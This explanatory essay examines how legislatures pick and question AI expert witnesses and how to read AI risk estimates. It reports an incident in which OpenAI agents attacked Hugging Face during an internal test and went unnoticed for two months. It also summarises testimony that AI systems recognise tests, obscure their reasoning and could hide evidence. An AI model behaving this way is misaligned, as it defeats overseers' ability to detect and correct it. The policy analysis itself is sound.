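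Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while Trump remains president. In earlier periods of divided government, the share of federal officials among House witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower than under unified government. The share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3 percent, was two points higher. Committees called fewer officials mainly when the subject was one of the president's priorities. AI is one of Trump's priorities, so outside scientists may find it slightly easier to be invited to testify next year.

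Committees also need staff who can find the right scientist. After the Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had used it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. Congress cut committee staff at the same time, and Ban and colleagues suspect that the remaining staff could not identify and prepare enough scientific witnesses. An understaffed committee would have good reason to call someone like Hinton, because its staff can tell he is an authority without reading his papers.

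The committee also affects the testimony. In their book, Ban and colleagues report that witnesses give more analytical testimony when more members attend and speak, and less when the committee is more polarised. Even a well-chosen scientist may therefore explain less to a polarised committee.

### Why new issues favour academics

Committees call academics to testify even though academics write in technical language and take years to finish their research. Dye argues in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, an unpublished working paper, that professors are among the few people ready to talk about a new subject when it suddenly reaches Congress. In Dye's account, think tanks and government agencies depend on donors and politicians who want useful results, so they avoid subjects that Congress may never take up. Professors earn promotion by impressing other professors, and some of them study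 such subjects anyway. The other experts catch up later, with reports that are easier to use.

To test this, Dye compared the official summary of each hearing from 1969 to 2021 with the summaries of earlier hearings on the same topic. To measure novelty, Dye counted the words in each summary that had never appeared before and calculated how heavily it relied on familiar ones. Dye also used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the average of the previous five Congresses. The academics in the data are researchers at the American universities that do the most research, excluding presidents, deans and other administrators.

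On all three measures of newness, academics made up a larger share of witnesses when the subject was new. Each new word in a summary was associated with an increase of about one percentage point. In Dye's simpler model, academics' share was about three points higher for a fairly unfamiliar subject than for a fairly familiar one (one standard deviation either side of the average). In the model with full controls, it was about six points higher. Think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share when the subject was new, so committees were not just calling more experts of every kind.

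The six-point figure is larger than the three-point figure even though its coefficient is smaller, apparently because Dye calculated it for the House science committee, where academics are probably common. Academics appear at 21 percent of all hearings and make up 18 percent of the panel when they do, or about 4 percent of all witnesses. At that level, Dye's coefficient implies a rise of little more than one point, from about 3.2 to 4.5 percent. That is still a large relative increase, but most witnesses on new subjects are not academics.

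Dye's theory predicts that AI pioneers will get their best access early, before think tanks and agencies take over. Russell fits the theory well, since he worked on keeping machines under human control long before senators asked him about it. Painter, of the specialised nonprofit METR, testified at the "Rogue AI" hearing, which fits the theory's prediction for a maturing subject, but one witness is weak evidence. Dye's comparison also leaves out companies, which are academics' main rivals in AI because they hold so much of the evidence. The list of universities is all American, so Dye would count Russell as an academic but not Hinton of Toronto or Bengio of Montreal.

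Both datasets end before 2023, but the early AI hearings are few enough to count. Blumenthal's subcommittee held three hearings on AI oversight between May and September 2023, with nine witnesses. Five came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia) and four were professors (Marcus, Bengio, Russell and Woodrow Hartzog, who teaches law). The academics' share was far above their usual 4 percent, while no witnesses came from unions or civil rights groups. But one chair chose these panels, and other chairs may have chosen differently.

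### What the pioneers are experts in

Supporters say the pioneers know how the systems work and have little to gain financially. Hinton's departure from Google and his regrets about his life's work add to his credibility. People usually find testimony more credible when it hurts the witness, and few scientists want to be remembered for inventing something that endangers everyone. Bengio has a modest interest, because LawZero needs funders who worry about unsafe AI. A committee should know about that interest, but it is not comparable to owning shares in an AI company.

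Critics reply that inventing a method does not make anyone an expert on its social effects or on the law. This objection applies to only some of Hinton's claims. He can explain with authority why engineers can't determine a trained network's behaviour by examining its millions of connections. His views on whether companies will replace their workers carry no special weight, since that depends on wages, customers and employment law. His expertise covers part of the question of loss of control, which depends on both how the systems behave and what companies and governments do to contain them. A chair who wants testimony on all three questions needs more than one kind of expert.

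Pioneers sometimes also pass on other people's forecasts. Two days before he met the EU's leaders in November 2026, Hinton said he had been warning people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. But the researcher Paul Christiano was now talking about 18 months, and Hinton planned to tell the leaders that, according to a post on Freedom Bunker. Christiano helped develop the training method behind today's chatbots and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He may be right, and his warning does not flatter OpenAI. But the leaders would have done better to hear the forecast from Christiano himself, who could explain his reasons and answer questions about his board position.

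Another complaint is that famous scientists crowd out researchers who study the harm AI does now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors argued in 2023 that talk of powerful future minds distracts from exploited workers, faked images and the concentration of power in a few companies. In May of that year, Hinton said Gebru's concerns were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Congress sets no limit on the number of witnesses, so a hearing can include both Hinton and researchers who study current harm, but each extra witness leaves members less time to question the others. Hinton may also draw more members to the hearing, which would give a lesser-known researcher a larger audience. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

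### LeCun's contrary case

Supporters of Hinton and Bengio can't dismiss LeCun as an outsider. On 19 September 2023 he testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee as Meta's chief AI scientist and argued that companies should release their models openly, so that many people can find and fix faults and no small group of firms controls the technology.

Bengio worries about the same openness, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how much harm a downloaded model makes possible. LeCun's argument is strong if the model gives an attacker little more than a search engine does, but it gets weaker as models become better at biology or hacking. A senator could ask for the latest test results on both.

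On loss of control, LeCun argues that language models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He adds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Bengio's argument about shutdown does not depend on such a wish, however. The Hugging Face attack also showed agents carrying out a long series of steps towards a goal. This counts against LeCun on planning, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close. LeCun, Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still doubted in September 2026 that it was imminent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*

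LeCun's views have matched his commercial interests. He worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, when he praised openness to the senators. He has since left to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and it stands to gain if investors think language models are a dead end. He held these views long before he founded the company, so money probably doesn't explain them.

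### Huang and the radiologists

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record in an interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, published on 23 September 2026. Nvidia has since announced his resignation. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster, Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

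Huang has a point, since Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. But Huang had just made a bolder forecast that was not based on research either. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero. Hinton's forecast covers 30 years, so the two don't conflict.

Huang told Klein that "all of [Hinton's] predictions have been wrong". *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (2026), Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of the interview, reports Huang as saying that he loves Hinton but hates his predictions. The best-known failed prediction dates from 2016, when Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected neural networks to outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals still need radiologists ten years later.

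Xataka's *No sé mi dirección y no me importa* reports that Huang explains Hinton's mistake by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. In Huang's view, AI has already taken over the task of examining scans, but hospitals now treat more patients and so need more radiologists. If so, Hinton was roughly right about what AI could do but wrong about its effect on jobs. Hinton made a similar distinction in 2025, when he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He admitted that his timing was wrong but stood by the direction of his prediction.

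That reply doesn't excuse the advice, because a country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be short of them. Legislators should be wary when Hinton gives a date or predicts what will happen to an occupation. But his predictions have also been too cautious. In 2023 he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

Huang's claim that every prediction failed is false. Hinton kept working on neural networks for decades while most of his field thought they were a dead end. In 2012 his students proved him right with a network trained on Nvidia graphics chips, and Nvidia has since become the world's most valuable company by selling chips for this kind of work.

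### Executives as witnesses

Executives know things that no professor can find out alone, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests, what went wrong inside the company, and how much it spends on safety. In the same week as Huang's CBS interview, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Altman, unlike Hinton, could have told a committee about these incidents before OpenAI published them.

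They also have much more to gain. Huang owned about 3.61 percent of Nvidia, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). CBS News put the company's value at $5.3 trillion in September, which would make his stake worth about $190 billion. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him on safety, he said Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of AI. This may be true in the long run, but Nvidia earns money when it sells a chip, however badly the buyer's model behaves later. In a CNN interview, Hinton made the same point about Nvidia's commercial interest, according to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

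Self-interest can also lead an executive to exaggerate danger. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports Huang's suspicion that industry leaders who warn of doom have ulterior motives. Huang told CBS that existing laws on product liability and computer crime are enough, and that talk of doom could help companies escape them. Strict new rules might also burden small competitors more than OpenAI or Anthropic. A warning from Amodei is therefore not clearly against his own interest, though he may believe it.

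Executives are most useful when members ask them for facts that someone else can check. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts 80 percent of its research and development into verification, or checking that a chip works as intended. He thought AI companies put about 80 percent into new capabilities and 20 percent into safety evaluation. Wallstreetcn gives no source for the AI companies' split, and Huang would not have seen their full accounts, but a committee could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for their own numbers under oath. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang also said that a company that can't control its model should not release it, and he supported outside auditors. Members could have asked him whether Nvidia would stop supplying a company that failed an audit.

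Current and former employees can supply some of the same knowledge without speaking for the company. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to Attack of the Fanboy. His estimate is as much a guess as Hinton's, but he can describe the experiments that worry him. In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from insiders, including former employees of OpenAI and Google. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, is known for her work on the harms AI already causes, so the attention given to famous pioneers had not entirely kept that subject out of the hearings.

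| Witness | Knows best | Possible interest | Who can check the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pioneer | How the methods work and where they may fail | Reputation, research funding, sometimes a company | A pioneer who disagrees |
| Company executive | Internal tests, incidents, spending and plans | Shares, sales, rules that hurt rivals | Auditors, employees, competitors |
| Current or former employee | What happens inside the company | Shares, a career, a grievance | Internal documents, colleagues |
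| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Tests across several companies' models | Depends on companies for access | Other evaluators |
| Economist or lawyer | Jobs, liability, how a rule would work | Clients, funders, earlier positions | Colleagues of another school |
| Person harmed by AI, or a researcher on such harm | What happened to real people | Compensation, a campaign | Case records, wider data |

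### Recognising a one-sided panel

Maya Kornberg, then a doctoral student at Oxford, tried to measure how balanced the witnesses at congressional hearings are. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, she describes scoring 678 testimonies from 120 hearings in 2015 and 2016. She counted each witness's positive and negative words, then worked out the share of witnesses at each hearing who were mostly positive. A perfectly balanced hearing would score 0.5, but the average was 0.84. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee came closest to balance, and the House Agriculture Committee was the most lopsided.

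This method would work badly for AI hearings. Hinton would use many negative words while supporting a bill to restrict AI, and Huang would sound cheerful while opposing it. The method also requires testimony that has already been given, so it can't help staff who are still choosing the panel.

Another of Kornberg's examples suggests a simpler check. The House science committee once held a hearing on climate change with a panel of witnesses whose earlier public statements showed that they were sceptics, even if their job titles did not. Staff planning an AI hearing should write down the main claim it is meant to examine, such as that companies could lose control of their systems within a few years, and look up what each witness has already said about it. If all the witnesses agree, as those at Sanders's briefing of 16 September did, the panel is one-sided, however varied their employers are.

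A panel can look balanced without testing anyone's argument. The EU's leaders invited both Mensch of Mistral and Hinton, but they asked Mensch to discuss Europe's competitiveness and Hinton to discuss society, security and international governance, so neither had to answer the other. It would have been better to ask both whether Europe can catch up with the United States and China without taking the risks that Hinton describes.

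The witness list can reveal other gaps, such as a hearing on unemployment without an economist. If the chair invited every witness, the minority has either given up its right to call someone or found nobody willing. Inviting one witness from each side, such as Hinton and LeCun, doesn't show members how opinion divides among other researchers. Members can ask each witness how many colleagues agree and what evidence would change their mind.

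## Explaining an uncertain danger to legislators

On 26 February 2026, Hinton had ten minutes to explain AI and its dangers to the Canadian Senate's committee on social affairs, science and technology. He planned to spend eight minutes on what AI is and two on the risks, because he imagined that many of the senators didn't really understand AI (Senate of Canada, 2026). Each senator then had four minutes for both a question and Hinton's answer.

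### The order of Hinton's argument

Hinton began with the benefits, saying that AI assistants would raise productivity in almost every industry, which would be wonderful if everyone shared the gains. He then listed existing harms, such as divisive online content, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords. He said new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets might follow soon. He turned last to machines more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control", he said, and he asked for research on how to prevent such machines from wanting to take over.

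A senator who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still agree with the first half of this list. But the list covers half a dozen problems, and each senator has only four minutes to ask about them.

Hinton spent the rest of his time on whether language models understand what they say. He described two old theories of meaning. In one, a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words. In the other, the meaning is a large set of features, so that "cat" activates features such as having whiskers and being a pet. A language model combines the two. It converts each word into features, lets the features of different words interact, and uses them to predict the features of the next word and then the word itself.

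Hinton compared words to LEGO blocks. A child can build the rough shape of a Porsche out of blocks, and people can model almost anything with words. But there are far more words than kinds of block, and each word has thousands of features instead of a few dimensions. Words also change shape to suit their context, and they fit together as if each had many hands that needed matching gloves on the other words. In this analogy, a person or a chatbot understands a sentence by adjusting all the shapes until the hands fit the gloves. Hinton concluded that people are creating "alien beings that really do understand", and said that most experts expect them to surpass humans within 20 years.

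This is a good picture of a language model. The hands and gloves correspond to attention, the mechanism that lets each word draw information from the others. But the picture doesn't help a senator judge the risk of losing control, because Hinton never told the committee why a machine would try to take control. He could have taken a minute to give the argument that Ma recounts, that taking control is often the quickest way to reach a goal. That argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand anything, which Marcus and others dispute.

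Senator Paulette Senior said she had followed "maybe half" of Hinton's opening statement. No senator asked about features, LEGO blocks or whether chatbots understand language. The explanation may still have convinced the senators that Hinton knew his subject.

### What the senators asked

The senators mostly asked Hinton what to do. Sharon Burey wanted to know what keeps him up at night and what legislators should do about it. Chantal Petitclerc asked where he would start regulating, and Flordeliz Osler asked what he would work on if he were a parliamentarian. When the chair, Rosemary Moodie, asked how urgently Canada needed legislation and in what areas, she remarked, "You keep hearing the same questions, Professor." Other senators asked about lost jobs, public education, a guaranteed income and Canadian data held by American companies.

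Hinton's main answer was that companies should have to test chatbots thoroughly before release and report the results. He thought it ought to be a crime to release one without extensive tests of whether it encourages suicide. When Petitclerc asked what else one could test for, Hinton suggested checking whether users can trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb, and how easily they can undo its safety training.

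These are sensible tests, but they would not detect a system that was likely to take control. Hinton asked only for more research on that danger, since perhaps 1 percent of AI researchers work on it. He explained that while people know how to prevent climate change, nobody knows the solution to the existential threat from AI.

He admitted ignorance on several other points. He could not say "anything sensible" about protecting Canadian data from the US government, and had "no idea" whether Canada could keep unregulated chatbots out. He referred a question about international bodies to Bengio and called himself "a complete amateur at policy". When Burey praised his foresight about radiologists, he told her the prediction had not come true. From answers like these, a committee can learn which of a witness's claims it can rely on, and staff can learn which questions to put to someone else, such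 as the three witnesses still waiting to testify that morning.

When asked about a forecast that AI would eliminate 300 million jobs by 2030, Hinton compared predicting the future during rapid progress to looking into fog, where you can see clearly for a short distance and nothing beyond it. He said nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years. But he had just told the committee what most experts expect within 20 years, and his best-known estimate of extinction risk covers 30 years. No senator asked how he reconciled these statements. He gave the committee no percentage for extinction, which was right if prediction is as limited as he said.

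### What a risk estimate must state

Legislators hear Hinton's percentage estimates of AI risk because he gives them to journalists. They can use such a number only if they know what event, period and conditions it refers to, and whether it is someone's judgement or the output of a model.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which event is being estimated. On a podcast in 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover that leaves most people dead at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune, 2023). Researchers' answers also vary with the wording of the question. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent across different wordings. Critics thought the survey's framing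 encouraged alarming answers.

People often quote a risk estimate without the period it covers. Hinton's familiar estimate of 10 to 20 percent, from December 2024, covers 30 years. On 9 September 2026, a BBC presenter asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. He replied that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Anyone who remembers only "10 percent" will think he hasn't changed his mind, but the same chance over a third of the time implies about three times the yearly risk.

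For legislators, the most important part of a risk estimate is the conditions attached to it. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). That condition naturally leads legislators to ask which steps would lower the probability, and by how much. If it were left out, the takeover would sound like a matter of chance that no parliament can influence.

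All of these figures are personal judgements. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" but that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). A few days later he told Australian radio that people were estimating by instinct, and that the range was well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). A range this wide can justify caution, but legislators can't use it to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

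A model might multiply the chance that companies build superintelligence by the chance that they lose control of it. Someone still has to guess both numbers, but critics can see which guess they reject. Surveys can also ask more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June that asked forecasters about harms of a stated size. Many of the questions also specified how fast AI would progress, so the answers partly show how much danger forecasters think rapid progress adds.

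### A worked example

Hinton's estimate covers 30 years, while Christiano's estimate from September 2026, a 15 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control, covers three. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) gives both. To put them on the same scale, suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the total risk over the period, then

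*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

For the lower end of Hinton's range, the formula gives 1 − 0.90^(1/30), or about 0.35 percent a year. For the upper end, it gives 1 − 0.80^(1/30), or about 0.74 percent. For Christiano, it gives 1 − 0.85^(1/3), or about 5.3 percent. The table applies the same formula to their other estimates.

| Who and when | Event | Chance and period | Stated condition | Average per year | Source |
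|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 10–20% in 30 years | None reported | 0.35–0.74% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10% in 10 years | None reported | 1.05% | NDTV Profit |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% in 3 years | None reported | 5.3% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 10% in 1 year | None reported | 10% | EconoTimes |
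| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50% in 3 years | Companies take no proactive steps | 21% | EconoTimes |

Christiano's 5.3 percent is between seven and fifteen times Hinton's older rate, but this doesn't mean he is that much more worried, because the two men were estimating different events. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better safeguards, and that "most people" could die as a result, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Humanity could survive that, whereas Hinton was estimating the risk of extinction. If one such loss of control in ten led to extinction, Christiano's figure would imply an extinction risk of about 0.5 percent a year, which is inside Hinton's range. If every loss of control led to extinction, the two would disagree sharply.

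Extinction could also happen without the loss of control that Christiano describes. For example, someone could use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. Hinton's estimate may include this possibility.

The constant rate is also unrealistic. If the danger comes from superintelligence, the risk is close to zero until someone builds it and much higher afterwards. The conversion adjusts for the difference between three years and 30, but it doesn't show what the risk will be in 2027.

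"Loss of control" needs a definition even when nobody gives a probability for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes grading such events by severity (how many people they harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). The Hugging Face attack would score low on both scales, while Christiano's event would score near the top of both. Yet Sanders described the attack as OpenAI losing control of a model. A senator who heard that, and then heard of a 15 percent chance of losing control, might reasonably think the figure referred to another break-in.

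### Time left to act and time until superintelligence

In September 2026, Hinton said that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He also said that forecasts for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in a few years, as NDTV Profit reported. The time left to act can run out well before anyone builds a superintelligence, because Congress needs months to pass a law and a new regulator needs longer to hire staff and write rules.

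News outlets soon confused the two periods. The Bulgarian site Taralej ran Hinton's sentences together, so he appeared to forecast superintelligence itself in about a year. According to the page description for Mathrubhumi's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress AI Is Nearing Human Loss of Control* (2026), he warned that AI could bypass human control within a year. A witness could prevent some of this confusion by giving both periods in one sentence and explaining why they differ.

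Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster who left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In his published opening remarks to the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September, he guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He did not say that superintelligence would exist by then, although he thinks companies plan to reach it this way.

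Unlike Hinton in Ottawa, Kokotajlo spent most of his time on how people might lose control. He told the senators that researchers now manage AI systems as if they were employees. Once AI does all the research, he said, people will be more like the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, and will depend on explanations that AI writes for them. He gave three reasons why people may not notice when something goes wrong, and senators can ask an AI company about each one. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, it is getting harder to follow their reasoning by reading what they write as they work, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

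By November, Hinton was quoting a shorter timeline of 18 months, which he attributed to Christiano and planned to mention to the EU's leaders in Dublin. In September, Christiano had written that OpenAI predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research in that time. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He may have been more definite in his Toronto lectures that November. But if Hinton's figure comes from the September statement, he planned to use a company's forecast about automating research as a warning about AI takeover.

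The leaders could have read other numbers the same week. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described the Toronto lectures, a series named after Hinton, as a "three-year alarm bell". Four days after the Dublin meeting, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported an estimate for a single year. All three numbers came from Christiano or people who had listened to him. They don't contradict each other, but a busy minister could easily think they do.

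### What the witnesses asked for

Hinton's February evidence to the Canadian senators no longer reflects his view on slowing AI down. He told them, "I don't believe in slowing it down", because he thought AI had too many good uses for a slowdown to be possible. In September he told reporters in Washington, "We need to slow down." The Hugging Face attack had happened in between, and by September he thought that AI had begun to design better AI.

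Later that month he asked for independent evaluators to test models on the government's behalf. He had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind, and Tegmark also wants an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone. The comparison is easy to follow. A company can't sell a drug until it has shown the agency evidence that the drug is safe and works, so the company bears the burden of proof.

But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, so an agency for AI would also need authority over what companies do inside their laboratories. Its tests would also face a problem that the FDA's don't, because an AI system, unlike a pill, can recognise that it is being tested. In February, Hinton told the senators that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them, which he called the "Volkswagen effect",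 after the carmaker's cheating in emissions tests. He said that researchers can avoid this with an AI system by freezing its connections while they measure its biases. Freezing keeps the system from changing, but it doesn't stop the system from recognising a test. For this reason, Kokotajlo expects that good behaviour in tests will soon be almost worthless as evidence.

Other proposals, including Kennedy's bill in the Senate, would require a way to shut AI systems down. In the House, Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems (Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*). Lieu's office lists several AI safety groups among the act's supporters, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

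When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he wanted Congress to study the technology first. The error-prone automatic summary from HuffPost Greece adds that he worried about the effect on innovation. That worry is weak for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can already switch it off easily. It is much stronger for models that anyone can download, because no developer can shut down thousands of private copies. A strict rule might therefore end the open release of advanced models, a practice LeCun defends.

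A shutdown mechanism also works only if somebody knows when to use it. Nobody would have used one during the two months when OpenAI's agents controlled the German wiki, because nobody had noticed. Paul could have used this to argue that Kennedy's bill was incomplete, but it is a poor argument for having no requirement at all.

Hinton acknowledges that rules have drawbacks. He told the Canadian senators that oil companies are right that environmental rules reduce how much oil they can get, but that this doesn't justify having no rules. In September he said that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. That comparison works as a reply to Paul, but it fits less well with Hinton's own call to slow down.

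Speaker Johnson objected that even an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China, according to WKAR, a public radio station. Hinton had offered the Canadian senators a partial answer. He said governments will only pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, but none of them wants AI to take over, just as neither side in the Cold War wanted a nuclear war. He said the two sides cooperated to prevent one in the 1950s, but the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests date from 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments. His example therefore suggests that shared interests may not be enough to produce cooperation until something goes wrong.

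Kokotajlo made two specific requests. The first was for far more openness from AI companies. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises, and compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The second was for companies to move computing power away from AI research. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and he suggested 10 percent as an example. He told the senators that if companies did this, progress towards automated research should visibly slow down.

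### Signs that an explanation has failed

The easiest mistake to notice is giving a probability without saying what it is the probability of. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported Hinton's 10 percent estimate alongside Christiano's warning about loss of control, under a headline that mentioned only extinction. After a briefing, an organiser can ask members what event the percentage referred to. If they can't say, it would have been better to leave the number out.

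A deadline for action can also pass without any visible change. Hinton's "maybe a year" for Congress to act runs out in the autumn of 2027. If there has been no disaster by then, his critics will probably count it as another failed prediction, like the one about radiologists, even though he wasn't predicting when disaster would strike. Nobody can check his deadline, because nobody can observe the moment when it becomes too late to act. Kokotajlo's date is easier to check, because companies will either have automated AI research by the end of 2028 or not. But he gave it a 50 percent chance, so neither result would prove him wrong.

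Listeners may remember an analogy but forget its point. Hinton had recently said on the radio that AI needs maternal instincts, meaning that researchers should try to build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her child. Senator Katherine Hay asked him how the government might legislate for that. He had to explain that nobody knows whether it is possible, which is why he wants research. He also told Hay that AI is not like climate change, because people know how to solve climate change. Later in the session, Senator Victor Boudreau said that AI needed a shared global approach, "like climate change", which was a reasonable point but not Hinton's. A witness can guard against this by explaining where the analogy stops applying.

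Some warnings include no proposal. Henry reports that Christiano ended his Toronto lecture by saying that whether the chance was "50% or 5% or 90%", a takeover was plausible enough that people needed to prepare for it. He did not say in the lecture what a parliament should do. He was much clearer about AI companies' work on better algorithms, telling an interviewer, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin. A committee's staff could start drafting a bill from that sentence, first deciding which research it would cover.

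## A worked example: the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023

Before any witness spoke on 25 July 2023, Senator Blumenthal said he had concluded that the United States needed some kind of regulatory agency for AI. He then listed possible rules, including licences for high-risk development, outside testing, labels on AI-generated content and access to data for researchers. Over the next two hours, Bengio, Russell and Amodei recommended most of the same things. About six weeks later, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that included many of these ideas.

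The hearing's official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lets readers check whether the senators listened to the scientists and wrote down what they heard.

### What the senators had heard by July

This was the second hearing in a series on AI oversight, after one on 16 May, according to Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*. At the May hearing, Senator Kennedy asked the witnesses, Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM, which reforms they would introduce if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, safety tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review before release, an agency with the power to recall products, and funding for safety research. Montgomery preferred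 regulating particular uses of AI over creating a new agency, and said companies should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Russell supported outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body, and acknowledged that the senators had already discussed all four. Earlier witnesses had said that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, should not cover AI. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill to exclude AI "based on that feedback". This is a senator's own account of testimony leading to a bill, although senators want to appear responsive to witnesses.

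Similar ideas were circulating outside the subcommittee. On 7 June, Curi reported that Hawley was showing colleagues his own five principles for AI legislation. The same month, the director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that Congress might need a new agency and licences for AI software.

### What the three witnesses claimed and recommended

Amodei made the most specific forecast. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said some of the necessary knowledge is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two or three years. He thought truly autonomous systems, which might threaten humanity, would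 take longer, but perhaps not much longer.

He recommended three things:

- The government should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the models stored on companies' servers.
- New models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and by the government's own security experts.
- Congress should pay for research on testing, because nobody could reliably find everything a model was able to do before the public started using it.

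Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) presented Anthropic as a company that wants to lead by example on safety. Anthropic would therefore have found such tests easier to pass than a less careful rival.

Bengio repeated his estimate that human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades. He was most worried that it might arrive within five years, because governments and scientists would need longer than that to prepare. In his written testimony, he named four factors in major harm that governments can influence: who has access to a powerful system, whether its goals match people's intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world.

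His recommendations to the senators were:

- National and international rules should include licences, independent audits and legal liability.
- Governments and companies should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable.
- Secure nonprofit laboratories in several countries should develop defences against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that escape human control or serve people with harmful aims.

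The much longer list in his written testimony includes registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, strict rules or bans for the kinds of advanced AI most likely to develop goals of their own, and a United Nations agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

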